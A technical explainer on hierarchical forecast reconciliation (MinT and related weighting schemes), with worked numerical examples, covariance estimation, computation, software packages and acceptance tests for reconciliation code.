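Reconciliation reduces the error covariance matrix W by WC′(CWC′)⁻¹CW, whose diagonal entries are 64/16 = 4 for T and 16/16 = 1 for each part. A series' error variance stays the same only if its error is uncorrelated with every incoherence, which makes its row of WC′ zero.

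The proof also covers every weighted sum of the series. If the firm earns 3 on each unit of A and 2 on each unit of B, reconciliation reduces the error variance of its revenue forecast from 9 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 52 to 9 × 3 + 4 × 3 − 12 = 27. For the difference A − B, the variance is 8 before and after reconciliation, because both forecasts rise by 2.5 and their difference stays at 20.

Wickramasuriya proved that, for every series, MinT's error variance is no larger than that of OLS or the base forecasts. OLS is guaranteed to reduce only the sum of the base forecasts' variances, not each one. Suppose the variance of A's error were 1 instead of 4. OLS would still cut the sum from 13 to 8.67, but it would raise A's variance from 1 to 1.78, while MinT would lower it to 0.92.

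Lower variances also mean shorter prediction intervals. If the errors are normal, the OLS interval for T in the original example is about 5% wider than the MinT interval. Principato and colleagues use trace inequalities of this kind to prove, without assuming normal errors, that reconciliation shrinks intervals overall, though they assume independent observations.

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows W. Wickramasuriya simulated a hierarchy of 43 series 1,000 times and estimated W from the errors. With 100 past observations, MinT with the plain sample covariance matrix cut the total mean squared error of new forecasts by 15.1%, compared with 4.3% for OLS. But forecasts for the six series in the middle level got 3.4% worse than their base forecasts, which could not happen with the true W. With 300 observations, they got only 0.2% worse. None of the errors in these simulations were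 negatively correlated. When some were, MinT improved the middle-level forecasts even with 100 observations.

### Two covariance matrices, one minimum

As Wickramasuriya proved, the regression's matrix Σ, which measures the base forecasts' deviations from the means, gives the same reconciled forecasts as W. The variance problem offers another way to see it. If GS = I, then

SGWG′S′ = SGΣG′S′ + SΩS′

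The last term, the unpredictable variation of the outcomes, doesn't depend on G, so the two objectives differ by a constant and the same G minimises both.

If the unpredictable parts of A and B are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the constant is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The base forecasts' error variances sum to 16, of which better forecasts could avoid at most 12. OLS reduces this avoidable part from 12 to 6.67, and MinT reduces it to 6. MinT therefore removes half of the error variance measured against the means, but 37.5% of the error variance measured against the outcomes. Only the outcomes can be observed, so empirical studies understate how much closer reconciliation brings the forecasts to the means.

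### Reconciliation as forecast combination

The base forecasts estimate the total in two ways, directly as 110 and as the sum of the parts, 60 + 40 = 100. Both estimates have an error variance of 8 and their errors are uncorrelated, so the average with the smallest variance weights them equally, which gives 105 with a variance of 4.

The same rule gives A's direct forecast a weight of 0.75 and the implied forecast of 70 a weight of 0.25, because their variances are 4 and 8 + 4 = 12 and the best weights are proportional to 1/4 and 1/12. The weighted average is 62.5, with a variance of 3. For B, the same weights on the direct forecast of 40 and the implied forecast of 50 give 42.5.

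Bates and Granger published the rule behind these weights in 1969, for combining several forecasts of one quantity. Let V be the covariance matrix of the competing forecasts' errors and 1 a column of ones. The weights that minimise the variance of an average whose weights sum to one are

w = V⁻¹1 / (1′V⁻¹1)

If two forecasts have errors with variances a and b and covariance c, the minimum-variance weight on the first is (b − c)/(a + b − 2c). If the errors of A and B had a covariance of 2, the two forecasts of A would have a covariance of −2. The direct forecast would get a weight of 14/20 = 0.7, and the combined forecast would be 63, the same as the projection formula gave earlier.

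The word "average" can mislead, because the weights can be negative. Suppose the errors of T and A had a covariance of 5 and B's error were uncorrelated with both. The weight on the implied forecast of A would be (4 − 5)/(4 + 12 − 10) = −1/6, and the reconciled forecast of A would be 58.33, below both 60 and 70. This is correct under those assumptions because the incoherence suggests that T's forecast is too high, and when it is, A's tends to be too high as well.

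In larger hierarchies a series has more than two forecasts. In August 2026 Xixi Li and three co-authors proved, in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, that MinT is exactly a set of Bates–Granger combinations, one for each bottom series. In the seven-series hierarchy of two products and two regions, they build four forecasts of A1:

- A1, its own base forecast
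- A − A2
- T − A2 − B1 − B2
- T − B − A2

In general there is one candidate for the series itself and one for each aggregate in the hierarchy. The paper proves that the unbiased linear reconciliations are exactly the combinations of these candidates with weights that sum to one, and that the weights with the smallest mean squared error reproduce MinT. It also proves that the forecaster can find the weights for each series separately, ignoring how its candidates covary with those for other series, which means solving four problems with four weights each instead of one problem with 16.

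The problem splits exactly into one problem per free series because each row of G has its own constraints and determines the variance of one free series. The rows that minimise these variances separately also minimise the sum of the variances of all the series, since weights on the series cancel out of the solution. The split also lets a forecaster estimate the rows of G one at a time, which matters when W is large.

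If all seven base errors are uncorrelated with variance 1, the weights for A1, in the order of the list, are 13/21, 5/21, 1/21 and 2/21, or about 62%, 24%, 5% and 10%. The error variance falls from 1 to 0.62. A 2021 method by Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, which the paper generalises, used only the aggregates that contain A1, so it left out T − B − A2. In this case the omission raises the variance only slightly, as the best combination of the other three has a variance of 0.64.

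The paper uses the weights to make reconciliation easier to explain. A retailer may not see why the forecast for bottled water in one shop depends on unrelated products, and a list of competing forecasts with percentages is easier to defend than a projection matrix. But the percentages depend on which candidates are on the list. The forecast A1 + (B − B1 − B2) is also valid, because B − B1 − B2 is zero for every outcome. If it replaces T − B − A2, the weight on the direct forecast rises from 62% to 71%, while the reconciled forecast stays the same. The paper excludes such candidates because they are hard to interpret, which is reasonable, but the percentages still depend on that choice as well as on the data.

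### Adding constraints to cut the variance further

If constraints supply extra forecasts of the same quantity, a forecaster can construct constraints to get more of them. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in three steps to series that need not be related by any constraint.

1. Form new series, called components, as weighted sums of the original ones. If Φ is the matrix of weights, the components are Φy.
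2. Forecast the original series and the components.
3. Project all the forecasts so that they satisfy the constraint that the components equal Φy. With the components listed last, the constraint matrix is (−Φ, I). The forecaster then keeps the forecasts of the original series and discards the rest.

In the running example, the firm cares only about A and B, and its forecasts of them have error variances of 4 each. It can define the series T = A + B, forecast it with an error variance of 8, and use that forecast to reduce the error variances of A and B to 3. If it also forecasts the difference A − B, with an error variance of 8 and an error uncorrelated with the others, the error variances of A and B fall to 2, half their original values.

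Adding a component can never raise the variances if the forecaster knows W, because giving the new forecast zero weight recovers the old result. Yang and colleagues prove this for each series and also find when the first component brings no gain. This happens when its error has the same covariances with the errors of the original series as the weighted sum of those errors would have. For example, a forecast of T equal to Â + B̂ plus unrelated noise adds no information to the other two forecasts, so the optimal projection gives it zero weight.

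To find where the method's gain comes from, Yang and colleagues simulated 70 series of 400 observations from a model in which each series depends on the past of the others, and they added up to 300 components. For forecasts from models that use only a series' own past, the mean squared error kept falling as the number of components grew, even when the weights were random. One step ahead, these forecasts became as accurate as those from a model with common factors after the method was applied to both. But forecasts from the true model did not improve, and neither did forecasts from a model of the correct form with estimated coefficients. The method therefore recovers information that a misspecified model missed, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the outcomes or, in this experiment, the error in estimating a correct model.

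In practice, the difficulty of estimating W limits the number of components. With 70 series and 300 components, W is a 370 × 370 matrix. The usual sample estimate can't be inverted when the series and components together outnumber the past errors, so Yang and colleagues shrink it towards a simpler matrix. On real data, including a large set of US macroeconomic series, they found that adding components did not always reduce the error further. They also found that principal components, the weighted sums that capture the most variation in the data, worked better than random ones.

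*REGAIN* (Li, Hu and Kang, 2026) instead searches for the weighted sums, or components, that most reduce the final error after reconciliation on past data, and tests each candidate on data held out from the search. A component that is easy to forecast may be redundant, and so less useful than one that is harder to forecast. For example, a forecast of T that is Â + B̂ plus noise of variance 0.1 has an error variance of 8.1 and leaves A's variance at 4, whereas an independent forecast of T with an error variance of 12 reduces A's variance to 3.2. The forecasts all come from one fixed pretrained model, so any improvement is due to the choice of components.

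If the series already form a hierarchy, the method adds the new constraints to the existing ones. Using air-pollution data from Beijing and tourism data from Australia, Li and colleagues found that components chosen this way can improve the final forecasts, most of all where combining the original forecasts could not correct their errors. They caution that the theorem concerns only variances. A component with a biased forecast can lower the variance of the reconciled forecasts but raise their mean squared error.

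## Choosing and estimating the weighting matrix

The minimum-variance proof assumes that W is the true covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, which forecasters don't know. Fixing a wrong W in advance doesn't bias the reconciled forecasts, but it loses some of the possible gain in accuracy and can make the forecasts for some series worse than their base forecasts. In practice, forecasters choose among five substitutes. In order of the data they need, these are the identity matrix, structural weights, error variances, the sample covariance matrix and a shrunk version of it.

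### Weights that need no past errors

OLS reconciliation sets W = I, which assumes that the forecast errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It suits forecasts with no record of past errors, such as a first round of managers' estimates, if the series are similar in size, though a total and its parts seldom are.

Structural weights correct for this by counting. They set

W = diag(S1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so each diagonal entry is the number of free series that add up to the series in question. The entries are 2, 1 and 1 in the running example and 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 in the seven-series hierarchy. The assumption is that all base errors are uncorrelated, that the parts have equal variances, and that an aggregate's variance grows in proportion to the number of its parts. The example gives (105, 62.5, 42.5), the same as variances of 8, 4 and 4, because only the ratios matter.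 For the firm with 99 products and one total, the total now absorbs 99/198, or half, of any gap, compared with 1% under OLS.

Structural weights work well when the parts are similar, such as the twelve months of a year. They work poorly for a retailer with one shop that sells 1,000 units and another that sells 10, because both shops get the same adjustment.

Structural weights also fail if S contains negative entries. In the toy national accounts, wages equal private plus public spending minus profits and taxes, so the row for wages sums to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The wage forecast then has zero variance, as if it were perfect, and W is no longer positive definite. Summing the squares of the entries fixes this, since the variances of uncorrelated terms add whatever the terms' signs. Wages then get 4, factor income 3 and GDP 2.

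### Estimating W from past errors

Suppose the firm has kept its forecasts for the last eight months and can compare them with the outcomes:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of T | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error of A | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Error of B | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Incoherence | 0 | −8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

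Write eₜ for the list of errors in month t and N for the number of months. The sample covariance matrix is the average of the products of the errors:

Ŵ = (1/N) Σ eₜeₜ′

The mean squares are 8, 4 and 4, and the products of errors from different series sum to zero, which gives the familiar W. Some versions subtract the mean error first, but that makes no difference here because the mean errors are zero.

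Variance weights keep only the diagonal of Ŵ, so W = diag(Ŵ). They require one number per series, so a short record is enough, and they account for differences in scale. But the method assumes that errors are uncorrelated. In software, it is often called weighted least squares (WLS).

The full sample matrix requires no assumption about the pattern of the errors, but it has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries to estimate, which is 6 for three series and 946 for 43. It suits a few series with a long record. If there are fewer past dates than series, the matrix has no inverse, so the regression form of reconciliation cannot be used.

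The shrunk matrix is a compromise:

Ŵ(δ) = δ diag(Ŵ) + (1 − δ)Ŵ, with δ between 0 and 1

The shrinkage estimator keeps the sample variances and multiplies every covariance by 1 − δ. The resulting matrix is positive definite for any δ above zero, provided every series has had some error. The usual rule sets δ to the sum of the sampling variances of the estimated correlations divided by the sum of the squared correlations. With 100 past errors, a weak estimated correlation has a sampling variance of about 0.01. If the estimated correlations are typically around 0.2, their squares are about 0.04 and δ is about a quarter. Shorter records give a larger δ. The method suits most hierarchies with dozens of series and a few years of monthly data, although shrinking toward zero correlation can be a poor choice.

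All three estimates depend on the choice of forecast errors. Software often uses a model's errors on the data it was fitted to, which are too small when the model is flexible. If only the model for T is flexible, its forecast looks more reliable than it is, and reconciliation adjusts the forecasts of the parts too much. If the firm kept the forecasts it issued, using their errors instead avoids this problem.

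### One matrix for every horizon

Errors one month ahead are the most plentiful, so forecasters usually estimate W from them and assume that the matrix h months ahead, W_h, has the same shape:

W_h = k_h W₁

The factor k_h appears once in WC′ and once, inverted, in (CWC′)⁻¹, so it cancels. The reconciled forecasts therefore don't require an estimate of k_h, though it does affect their prediction intervals. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* uses the same W at every horizon within each dataset, for electricity forecasts up to seven days ahead and unemployment forecasts up to twelve months ahead.

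The assumption fails if errors grow at different rates. Suppose T drifts, so its error variance reaches 32 four months ahead, while A and B return to their averages and their variances reach only 5. T should then absorb 32/42 of the gap, which gives reconciled forecasts of (102.38, 61.19, 41.19) instead of (105, 62.5, 42.5). A forecaster with a long record can estimate W_h directly from past errors at that horizon. Because those errors cover overlapping periods, they are partly caused by the same shocks, so 60 of them hold less information than 60 one-step errors.

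### Past errors regressed on past incoherence

The reconciliation formula uses W only through WC′ and CWC′, so errors in W that leave these products unchanged don't affect the reconciled forecasts. This also makes the sample version of MinT much simpler than it looks.

Write zₜ = Cŷₜ for the incoherence at date t. Outcomes satisfy Cy = 0, so Ceₜ = −zₜ, and therefore

ŴC′ = −(1/N) Σ eₜzₜ′ and CŴC′ = (1/N) Σ zₜzₜ′

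Putting these into the formula gives

ỹ = ŷ + (Σ eₜzₜ′)(Σ zₜzₜ′)⁻¹Cŷ

The matrix in front of Cŷ holds the least-squares coefficients from regressing past errors on past incoherence without an intercept. Nguyen and colleagues derived this result in 2026. In the eight months above, the squared incoherence sums to 128, and the products of incoherence with the errors of T, A and B sum to −64, 32 and 32, so the slopes are −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This month's incoherence is 10, so the predicted errors are −5, 2.5 and 2.5. Adding them to (110, 60, 40) gives (105, 62.5, 42.5).

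Each regression has one regressor per constraint, however many series there are. The tourism data that Nguyen and colleagues use have 112 series and 35 constraints, so W has 6,328 distinct entries, but each regression has only 35 coefficients. The calculation therefore needs at least 35 past dates rather than 112. That is still demanding, because their first training window of 120 months has only about three and a half months per coefficient.

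After eight months, the regression slope for A is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.16, so the adjustment of 2.5 has a standard error of about 1.6. Eighty months with the same pattern would reduce the slope's standard error to 0.05.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only Σ zₜzₜ′ needs shrinking, a matrix with 35 rows in their data instead of 112. They liken this to Halbert White's 1980 result that inference about regression coefficients doesn't require the full covariance matrix of the errors. Their experiments don't try this kind of shrinkage, which needs care to keep the forecasts coherent. In the example, adding 128 to the sum of squares halves all three slopes and gives (107.5, 61.25, 41.25), which isn't coherent. Adjusting only A and B and then summing them gives the coherent forecast (102.5, 61.25, 41.25). More shrinkage of this kind moves the result towards the bottom-up forecast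 (100, 60, 40), whereas shrinking the covariances in Ŵ moves it towards the forecast from variance weights, so the choice of what to shrink also determines the method a forecaster falls back on when data are scarce.

### How correlation changes the answer

Suppose the errors of T and A have a covariance of 5 and everything else stays the same. Then WC′ = (3, 1, −4) and CWC′ = 6, so the reconciled forecast is (105, 58.33, 46.67). As the combination weights already showed, A falls even though the base forecasts of the parts add up to less than that of the total. With a covariance of 4, A stays at 60. Above 4, A falls, so B has to rise by enough to close the gap left after T is adjusted and to offset the fall in A.

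If the covariance is real, ignoring it is costly. Variance weights would raise A's error variance from 4 to 4.88. But eight months of data can easily produce a covariance that isn't there, and acting on a false one costs even more. The table gives the sum of the three true error variances in each case:

| Weights | Reconciled forecast | True covariance 5 | True covariance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base forecast) | (110, 60, 40) | 16 | 16 |
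| Identity | (106.67, 63.33, 43.33) | 14 | 10.67 |
| Structural, or variances | (105, 62.5, 42.5) | 13.75 | 10 |
| Shrunk, δ = 0.4 | (105, 61, 44) | 12.52 | 10.72 |
| Full, with covariance 5 | (105, 58.33, 46.67) | 11.67 | 15.56 |

Wrongly ignoring the covariance adds 2.08 to the smallest possible sum, and wrongly including it adds 5.56. The shrunk matrix is not the best choice in either case, but it adds less than 1 in both.

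### How the estimators compare

Wickramasuriya's 2021 simulation of 43 series, which showed how sample MinT can harm a middle level, also compared the other estimators. Each run generated 101, 301 or 501 observations per series and held out the last one as the test. The table shows the change in total squared error relative to the base forecasts, first when no two parts had negatively correlated shocks and then when the correlations had mixed signs:

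| Method | 100, none negative | 300, none negative | 500, none negative | 100, mixed | 300, mixed | 500, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −4.6% | −3.0% | −7.4% | −17.4% | −16.2% | −16.2% |
| OLS | −4.3% | −3.7% | −3.7% | −6.4% | −6.2% | −5.8% |
| Variances | −14.0% | −13.0% | −15.5% | −28.8% | −27.3% | −27.7% |
| Sample covariance | −15.1% | −19.5% | −23.5% | −34.3% | −36.4% | −37.9% |
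| Shrunk covariance | −17.3% | −19.3% | −23.0% | −35.0% | −36.0% | −37.7% |

Most of the gain comes from estimating the variances accurately. Including covariances adds a few points with 100 observations and more with longer records. Shrinkage helps with 100 observations but makes almost no difference with 300 or more.

On the training data, the sample covariance necessarily beat the shrunk one at every length, because sample MinT has the smallest sum of squared past errors of all projections onto the coherent subspace. Learning a projection by minimising that sum without a penalty therefore gives sample MinT. Testing whether a simpler W is better requires new data.

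Covariances have been less helpful on real data. Wickramasuriya also reconciled monthly Australian tourism, split into seven states and territories, with rolling windows of 120 months. Variance weights cut the squared error by 1.9% and the shrunk matrix cut it by 0.9%, but the sample matrix raised it by 2.5%. The main reason may be that the models' errors on new months were related differently from their errors on the training months. Noise in the estimates is a less likely explanation, because this hierarchy has one constraint and each regression therefore has one coefficient. Similarly, in the 2026 tourism results of Nguyen and colleagues, OLS reduced the average error while shrunk MinT increased it.

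### Better targets and penalised weights

Shrinking correlations to zero makes little sense if most errors move together, as when a recession lowers sales everywhere. *A Forecast Combination Framework* therefore shrinks the sample matrix towards one with a single common factor, the average error across all series. Under this model, each series' error is a multiple of that factor plus its own noise. If β lists the multiples, τ² is the variance of the factor and D is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances, the target is τ²ββ′ + D. This target requires estimating about two numbers per series and still allows every pair of errors to be correlated.

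The paper's second idea is to stabilise the combination weights themselves by adding a penalty that pulls the weights for each part towards equality. With the penalty, computing the weights separately for each series no longer gives the same result as computing them jointly, because the separate computation ignores how the errors for different parts covary.

The authors tried both ideas on a year of daily Australian electricity generation (23 series) and on 163 months of Australian unemployment (63 series). The figures are reductions in root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, relative to the base forecasts. For the penalised rows they come from the best of the four versions tried:

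| Weights | Electricity | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Sample covariance | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Shrunk towards zero correlation | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Shrunk towards one factor | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Sample covariance, penalised | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| One factor, penalised | 4.4% | 10.1% |

The penalised rows look better than they should because the best version was picked after seeing the results. The differences are tiny for electricity anyway, but they are large for unemployment, where the usual shrunk matrix did worse than OLS. No method improved the forecast of total unemployment: the best reconciled error was 125.7, compared with a base error of 115.6.

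Equal weights are also an odd target. In the running example, equal weights on the two forecasts of each part give (110, 65, 45), the same as holding the total fixed, which doesn't reduce the summed variance. With 99 products, each product would rise by half the gap, and the reconciled total would overshoot the sum of the product forecasts by almost 50 times the gap. The penalty can help only if it stays weak, and its strength is chosen on held-out data.

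### Planning for the worst W

Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, treat W⁻¹ as uncertain. They resample the past dates 5,000 times and estimate W⁻¹ from each sample to get a range for every entry. They then choose the matrix P, which turns base forecasts into forecasts of the parts, to minimise the weighted sum of squared past errors under the worst W⁻¹ within these ranges. They drop the condition that keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased.

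Unless several solutions tie, the method gives the same forecasts as an ordinary regression of each part on all the base forecasts, however wide the range. Outcomes are coherent, so the error of the whole list is S(b − Pŷ), where b holds the outcomes of the parts. The regression minimises every weighted sum of these squared errors at once, so it also minimises the worst one. The method's gains and losses therefore come from dropping the unbiasedness condition.

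The results fit this reading. On Walmart sales (14 series, 261 weeks), the method cut the error for individual stores by 25%, compared with 13% for MinT. On Australian tourism (35 series, 68 quarters), it cut the error for the most detailed zones by only 16%, compared with 39% for MinT, though it did better on the national total. Aikawa and colleagues suggest that their estimate of W was already close to the truth for tourism. But 68 quarters is also very little data for 35 regressors. In Wickramasuriya's simulation without negative correlations, the same regression raised the squared error by 9.2% with 100 observations and cut it by 31.0% with 500.

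### Outliers

Squared errors give extreme months a lot of influence. Suppose the firm adds a ninth month to its record, in which the forecasts of T and A were exactly right but someone typed B's forecast 40 units too high. This one typing error now determines almost the whole adjustment: it raises the slope for B from 0.25 to 0.94 and changes the reconciled forecast to (109.63, 60.19, 49.44).

Robust estimators limit this influence. M-estimation replaces the squared error with a measure that grows more slowly for large errors, and a cruder method caps the errors before computing Ŵ. Capping them at 6 in the example gives (106.10, 61.95, 44.15), much closer to the original answer. Limiting the influence of a typing error is appropriate, but it may not be for a real collapse in B's sales, because the collapse shows how unreliable B's forecast can be. The forecaster has to check what happened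 that month before deciding.

### Signs of a bad W

A sample matrix is singular, so it can't be inverted, if it is estimated from too few past dates or includes the same series twice. The constraint form of the formula can still work in the first case, because it inverts only CWC′. But CWC′ is also singular if some combination of the past incoherences was always zero, for example because the firm used bottom-up forecasts until last month. A nearly singular matrix is more dangerous, because the software returns an answer without a warning.

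**Extreme weights.** The coefficient that multiplies the incoherence for a series can't exceed the standard deviation of that series' error divided by the standard deviation of the incoherence. In the example, the limit for T is 2.83/4, or 0.71. If past forecasts had nearly added up, so that the incoherence had a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would be 5.7, and an incoherence of 1 could move T by almost 6. The largest singular value of M is a useful summary because its square is the largest factor by which reconciliation can multiply the unweighted sum of squared errors. This singular value rises from 1.06 with uncorrelated errors to 1.47 with the covariance of 5, so the sum can then more than double.

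**Sharp changes between forecast dates.** Leaving out one month at a time from the original eight moves T's share of the adjustment between 43% and 57% and B's between 21% and 36%. If the shares swing this much whenever a new month arrives, the forecasts will move for reasons unrelated to sales. More shrinkage, a longer record or structural weights will steady them. After a lasting shift, such as replacing its model for T, the firm should drop the old errors because they come from a forecast it no longer makes, even if that leaves too few to estimate any covariances.

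## Computing the result and checking it

The projection formula contains an inverse, but a program doesn't need to compute it. Given C, W and the base forecast, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the incoherence, z = Cŷ.
2. Form the p × p matrix CWC′.
3. Solve the equations (CWC′)λ = z for λ.
4. Subtract WC′λ from ŷ.

In the running example, λ is 0.625 and the result is (105, 62.5, 42.5), as before.

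With several constraints, the usual way to do step 3 is a Cholesky factorisation. Because CWC′ is symmetric and positive definite, it equals FF′ for some matrix F with only zeros above its diagonal. When the finance department fixes the total at 110, these matrices are

```
   CWC′ =  16  8        F =  4  0
            8  8             2  2
```

and z = (10, 0). The program first solves Fu = z from the top row down: 4u₁ = 10 gives u₁ = 2.5, and 2u₁ + 2u₂ = 0 gives u₂ = −2.5. It then solves F′λ = u from the bottom row up: 2λ₂ = −2.5 gives λ₂ = −1.25, and 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 2.5 gives λ₁ = 1.25. These are the multipliers found earlier.

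Factorising takes about p³/3 arithmetic operations, a third of what the full inverse needs. If the next twelve months share the same W, one factorisation is enough for all twelve. The factorisation also checks the inputs, because if it requires the square root of zero or a negative number, C has a redundant row or W is not positive definite.

### Comparing the two forms

As Girolimetto and Di Fonzo note, the constraint form should need less work, because it inverts one p × p matrix, whereas the regression form inverts an n × n matrix and an (n − p) × (n − p) one. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size. The Australian tourism data in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, by Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), have 525 series, 304 of them at the bottom level, so p is 221 and the regression form takes about (525³ + 304³)/221³ = 16 times as much work.

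Most of that difference disappears if W is diagonal, because inverting a diagonal matrix takes almost no computation, and the ratio is then 2.6. The regression form can even take less computation when there are more constraints than free series. For example, monthly data aggregated over every period that divides the year have 16 constraints but only 12 free values.

### Very large problems

Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation*, reconciled 4,185,173,500 retail demand forecasts subject to 47,213 constraints. Separate teams had forecast sales over 18 months by item and week, by product group and day, and by several broader categories. If constraints link only series at the same date, a program can reconcile each date separately, which keeps most problems small. Here the constraints also tied days to weeks and months, so the dates could not be reconciled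 separately.

C has about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would fill 1,600 terabytes if stored in full, while the machine had 8 terabytes of memory. But nearly all the entries are zero, and sparse storage keeps only the non-zero ones and their positions. Each item's weekly forecast appears in just one constraint, which ties it to its product group, so C has roughly one non-zero entry per forecast. At 16 bytes each, these entries fit in about 70 gigabytes.

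W has to be sparse too, since a full covariance matrix would have more than 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues use a diagonal W. The matrix CWC′ fits in 18 gigabytes even if none of its entries is zero. Building it takes little computation because, with a diagonal W, a series contributes to an entry only if it appears in both of the corresponding constraints.

To build C, the program stacks the teams' tables into one and groups the rows by the columns that two tables share, such as product group and week. Each group gives one constraint, with coefficients of 1 for rows from the first table and −1 for rows from the second. Building C took less than an hour, and the closed-form solution then took 17.2 minutes.

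In the paper, W is the matrix called W⁻¹ above, so anyone copying its formula has to swap the two. Its weights are an importance score divided by the square of the base forecast, so that equal percentage changes count equally. The scores are judgements, set at 1 for items, 1,000 for daily forecasts and 50,000 for monthly ones. In one segment, the reconciled forecast missed actual sales by 0.82%, compared with 0.03% for the best input forecast and 1.2% for the worst. After Wang and colleagues raised the scores of the forecasts that had proved accurate, the reconciled forecast's error fell to 0.28%, still larger than the best input's.

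Another option is to break a large hierarchy into smaller ones, at random or by clustering, and reconcile within each, as Petropoulos, Hollyman and Spiliotis do in *Scalable forecast reconciliation through (un)guided sub-hierarchies*.

### Software

The R package FoReco and the Python package HierarchicalForecast, from the company Nixtla, both reconcile forecasts that the user has made elsewhere. Their main functions take these inputs:

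| Input | FoReco, `csrec()` | HierarchicalForecast, `MinTrace` |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | `base`, a matrix with one column per series | `Y_hat_df`, a data frame |
| Constraints | `agg_mat`, the block L of S, or `cons_mat`, which is C | `S_df`, the whole summing matrix, and `tags`, which lists the series at each level |
| Past errors | `res`, a matrix of errors | `Y_df`, a data frame of past values and fitted values |
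| Choice of W | `comb`: `ols`, `str`, `wls`, `sam`, `shr` | `method`: `ols`, `wls_struct`, `wls_var`, `mint_cov`, `mint_shrink` |
| Non-negative results | `nn`, a choice of five algorithms | `nonnegative=True` |

W can be the identity matrix, structural weights, error variances, the sample covariance matrix, or a shrunk version of the sample covariance matrix. Only the last three need past errors. FoReco uses the identity matrix (`ols`) by default, so if a user supplies only forecasts and constraints, the adjustments don't account for each series' size or reliability.

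Nixtla defines the summing matrix as containing only zeros and ones, so its definition doesn't cover national accounts whose summing matrix has entries of −1. FoReco accepts any linear constraints. For large hierarchies, HierarchicalForecast has a sparse version, `MinTraceSparse`, which offers only the three diagonal choices of W.

A companion R package, FoRecoML, replaces the projection with machine learning. Besides the new base forecasts and the constraints, it needs past base forecasts (`hat`) and the matching outcomes of the bottom series (`obs`). It trains a model, such as a random forest, to predict each bottom series from the base forecasts, then sums those predictions to get the upper series. The resulting forecasts are coherent, but the method has no matrix M and can change base forecasts that are already coherent.

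### Acceptance tests

Five tests check a linear reconciliation program. In FoReco the function `csprojmat()` returns the matrix M that they need.

| Test | In the example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Cỹ = 0 | 105 − 62.5 − 42.5 = 0 | The forecasts don't add up, often because someone rounded or clipped them afterwards |
| M² = M | Reconciling (105, 62.5, 42.5) again changes nothing | M is not a projection, perhaps because WC′ and CWC′ used different versions of W |
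| MS = S | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are unchanged | The method can bias unbiased forecasts, as fixed-share top-down forecasting does |
| Trace of M = n − p | 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2 | If too large, a constraint is missing; if too small, there is an extra one, such as a fixed total |
| A coherent input is unchanged | (100, 60, 40) stays the same | The same as for MS = S, but this test doesn't require M |

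The first test needs a tolerance because of floating-point rounding. On a problem with 106,408 forecasts, the closed-form solution of Wang and colleagues missed the constraints by about 10⁻⁶. A much larger gap has another cause, such as the small number some programs add to the diagonal of CWC′ for stability. Adding 1 in the example gives λ = 10/17 and leaves an incoherence of 0.59. Rounding to whole units can also break the constraint. R and Python round halves to the nearest even number, which turns (105, 62.5, 42.5) into (105, 62, 42). Rounding the parts and then adding them gives (104, 62, 42).

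The first test should use the series' names rather than the matrix C, because a test that uses C would repeat any error in C. For example, if the program reads the forecasts in the order A, B, T but C is written for the order T, A, B, the result is (105, 17.5, 87.5), which satisfies Cỹ = 0 but assigns 105 to A and 87.5 to the total. The trace always equals n minus the number of rows in C, even if those rows are wrong, so the n − p in its test should come from a separate count of the free series.

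M² = M does not imply MS = S, as top-down forecasting with equal shares showed, and coherence implies neither. Nixtla's documentation misprints the MinT formula as (S′WS)⁻¹S′W⁻¹, where the first W should be W⁻¹. Code that followed this misprint would turn (110, 60, 40) into about (2.63, 1.94, 0.69). These figures add up, so the first test passes, but M² = M and MS = S both fail, and the trace of M is 0.09 instead of 2.

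For very large problems, M has too many entries to store. A program can instead draw random values for the free series, build a coherent vector from them and check that reconciliation returns it unchanged. A single random vector catches almost any failure of MS = S. A vector of round numbers such as (100, 60, 40) can miss one, because top-down forecasting with shares of 60% and 40% returns that vector unchanged but changes other coherent vectors.

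None of the five tests detects a wrong W. If the variances of T and A are swapped, so that they are 4 and 8, the program returns (107.5, 65, 42.5) and passes every test. It fails a sixth test, which checks that MW is symmetric when W is the correct matrix. With the right M, the entry of MW for T and A is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the entry for A and T is 0.25 × 8 = 2. With the M computed from the swapped variances, they are 1 and 4. A program that has fallen back on OLS also fails this test.

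### Forecasts that must not be negative

Reconciliation can produce negative forecasts for quantities that can't be negative, such as sales, even if every base forecast is positive, as Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2020) note in *Optimal non-negative forecast reconciliation*. Suppose the base forecast is (100, 110, 2), with variances of 8, 4 and 4 as before. The incoherence is −12, so λ is −0.75 and the reconciled forecast is (106, 107, −1). Small series next to large ones are the most likely to get negative forecasts, because their adjustment depends on the variances and not on how close they are to zero.

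The direct remedy is to add the condition y ≥ 0 to the minimisation. In the example, B becomes 0, so T must equal A, and their best common value is the weighted average of 100 and 110, with weights 1/8 and 1/4. The result is (106.67, 106.67, 0). Its squared weighted distance from the base forecast is 9.33, compared with 9 without the condition.

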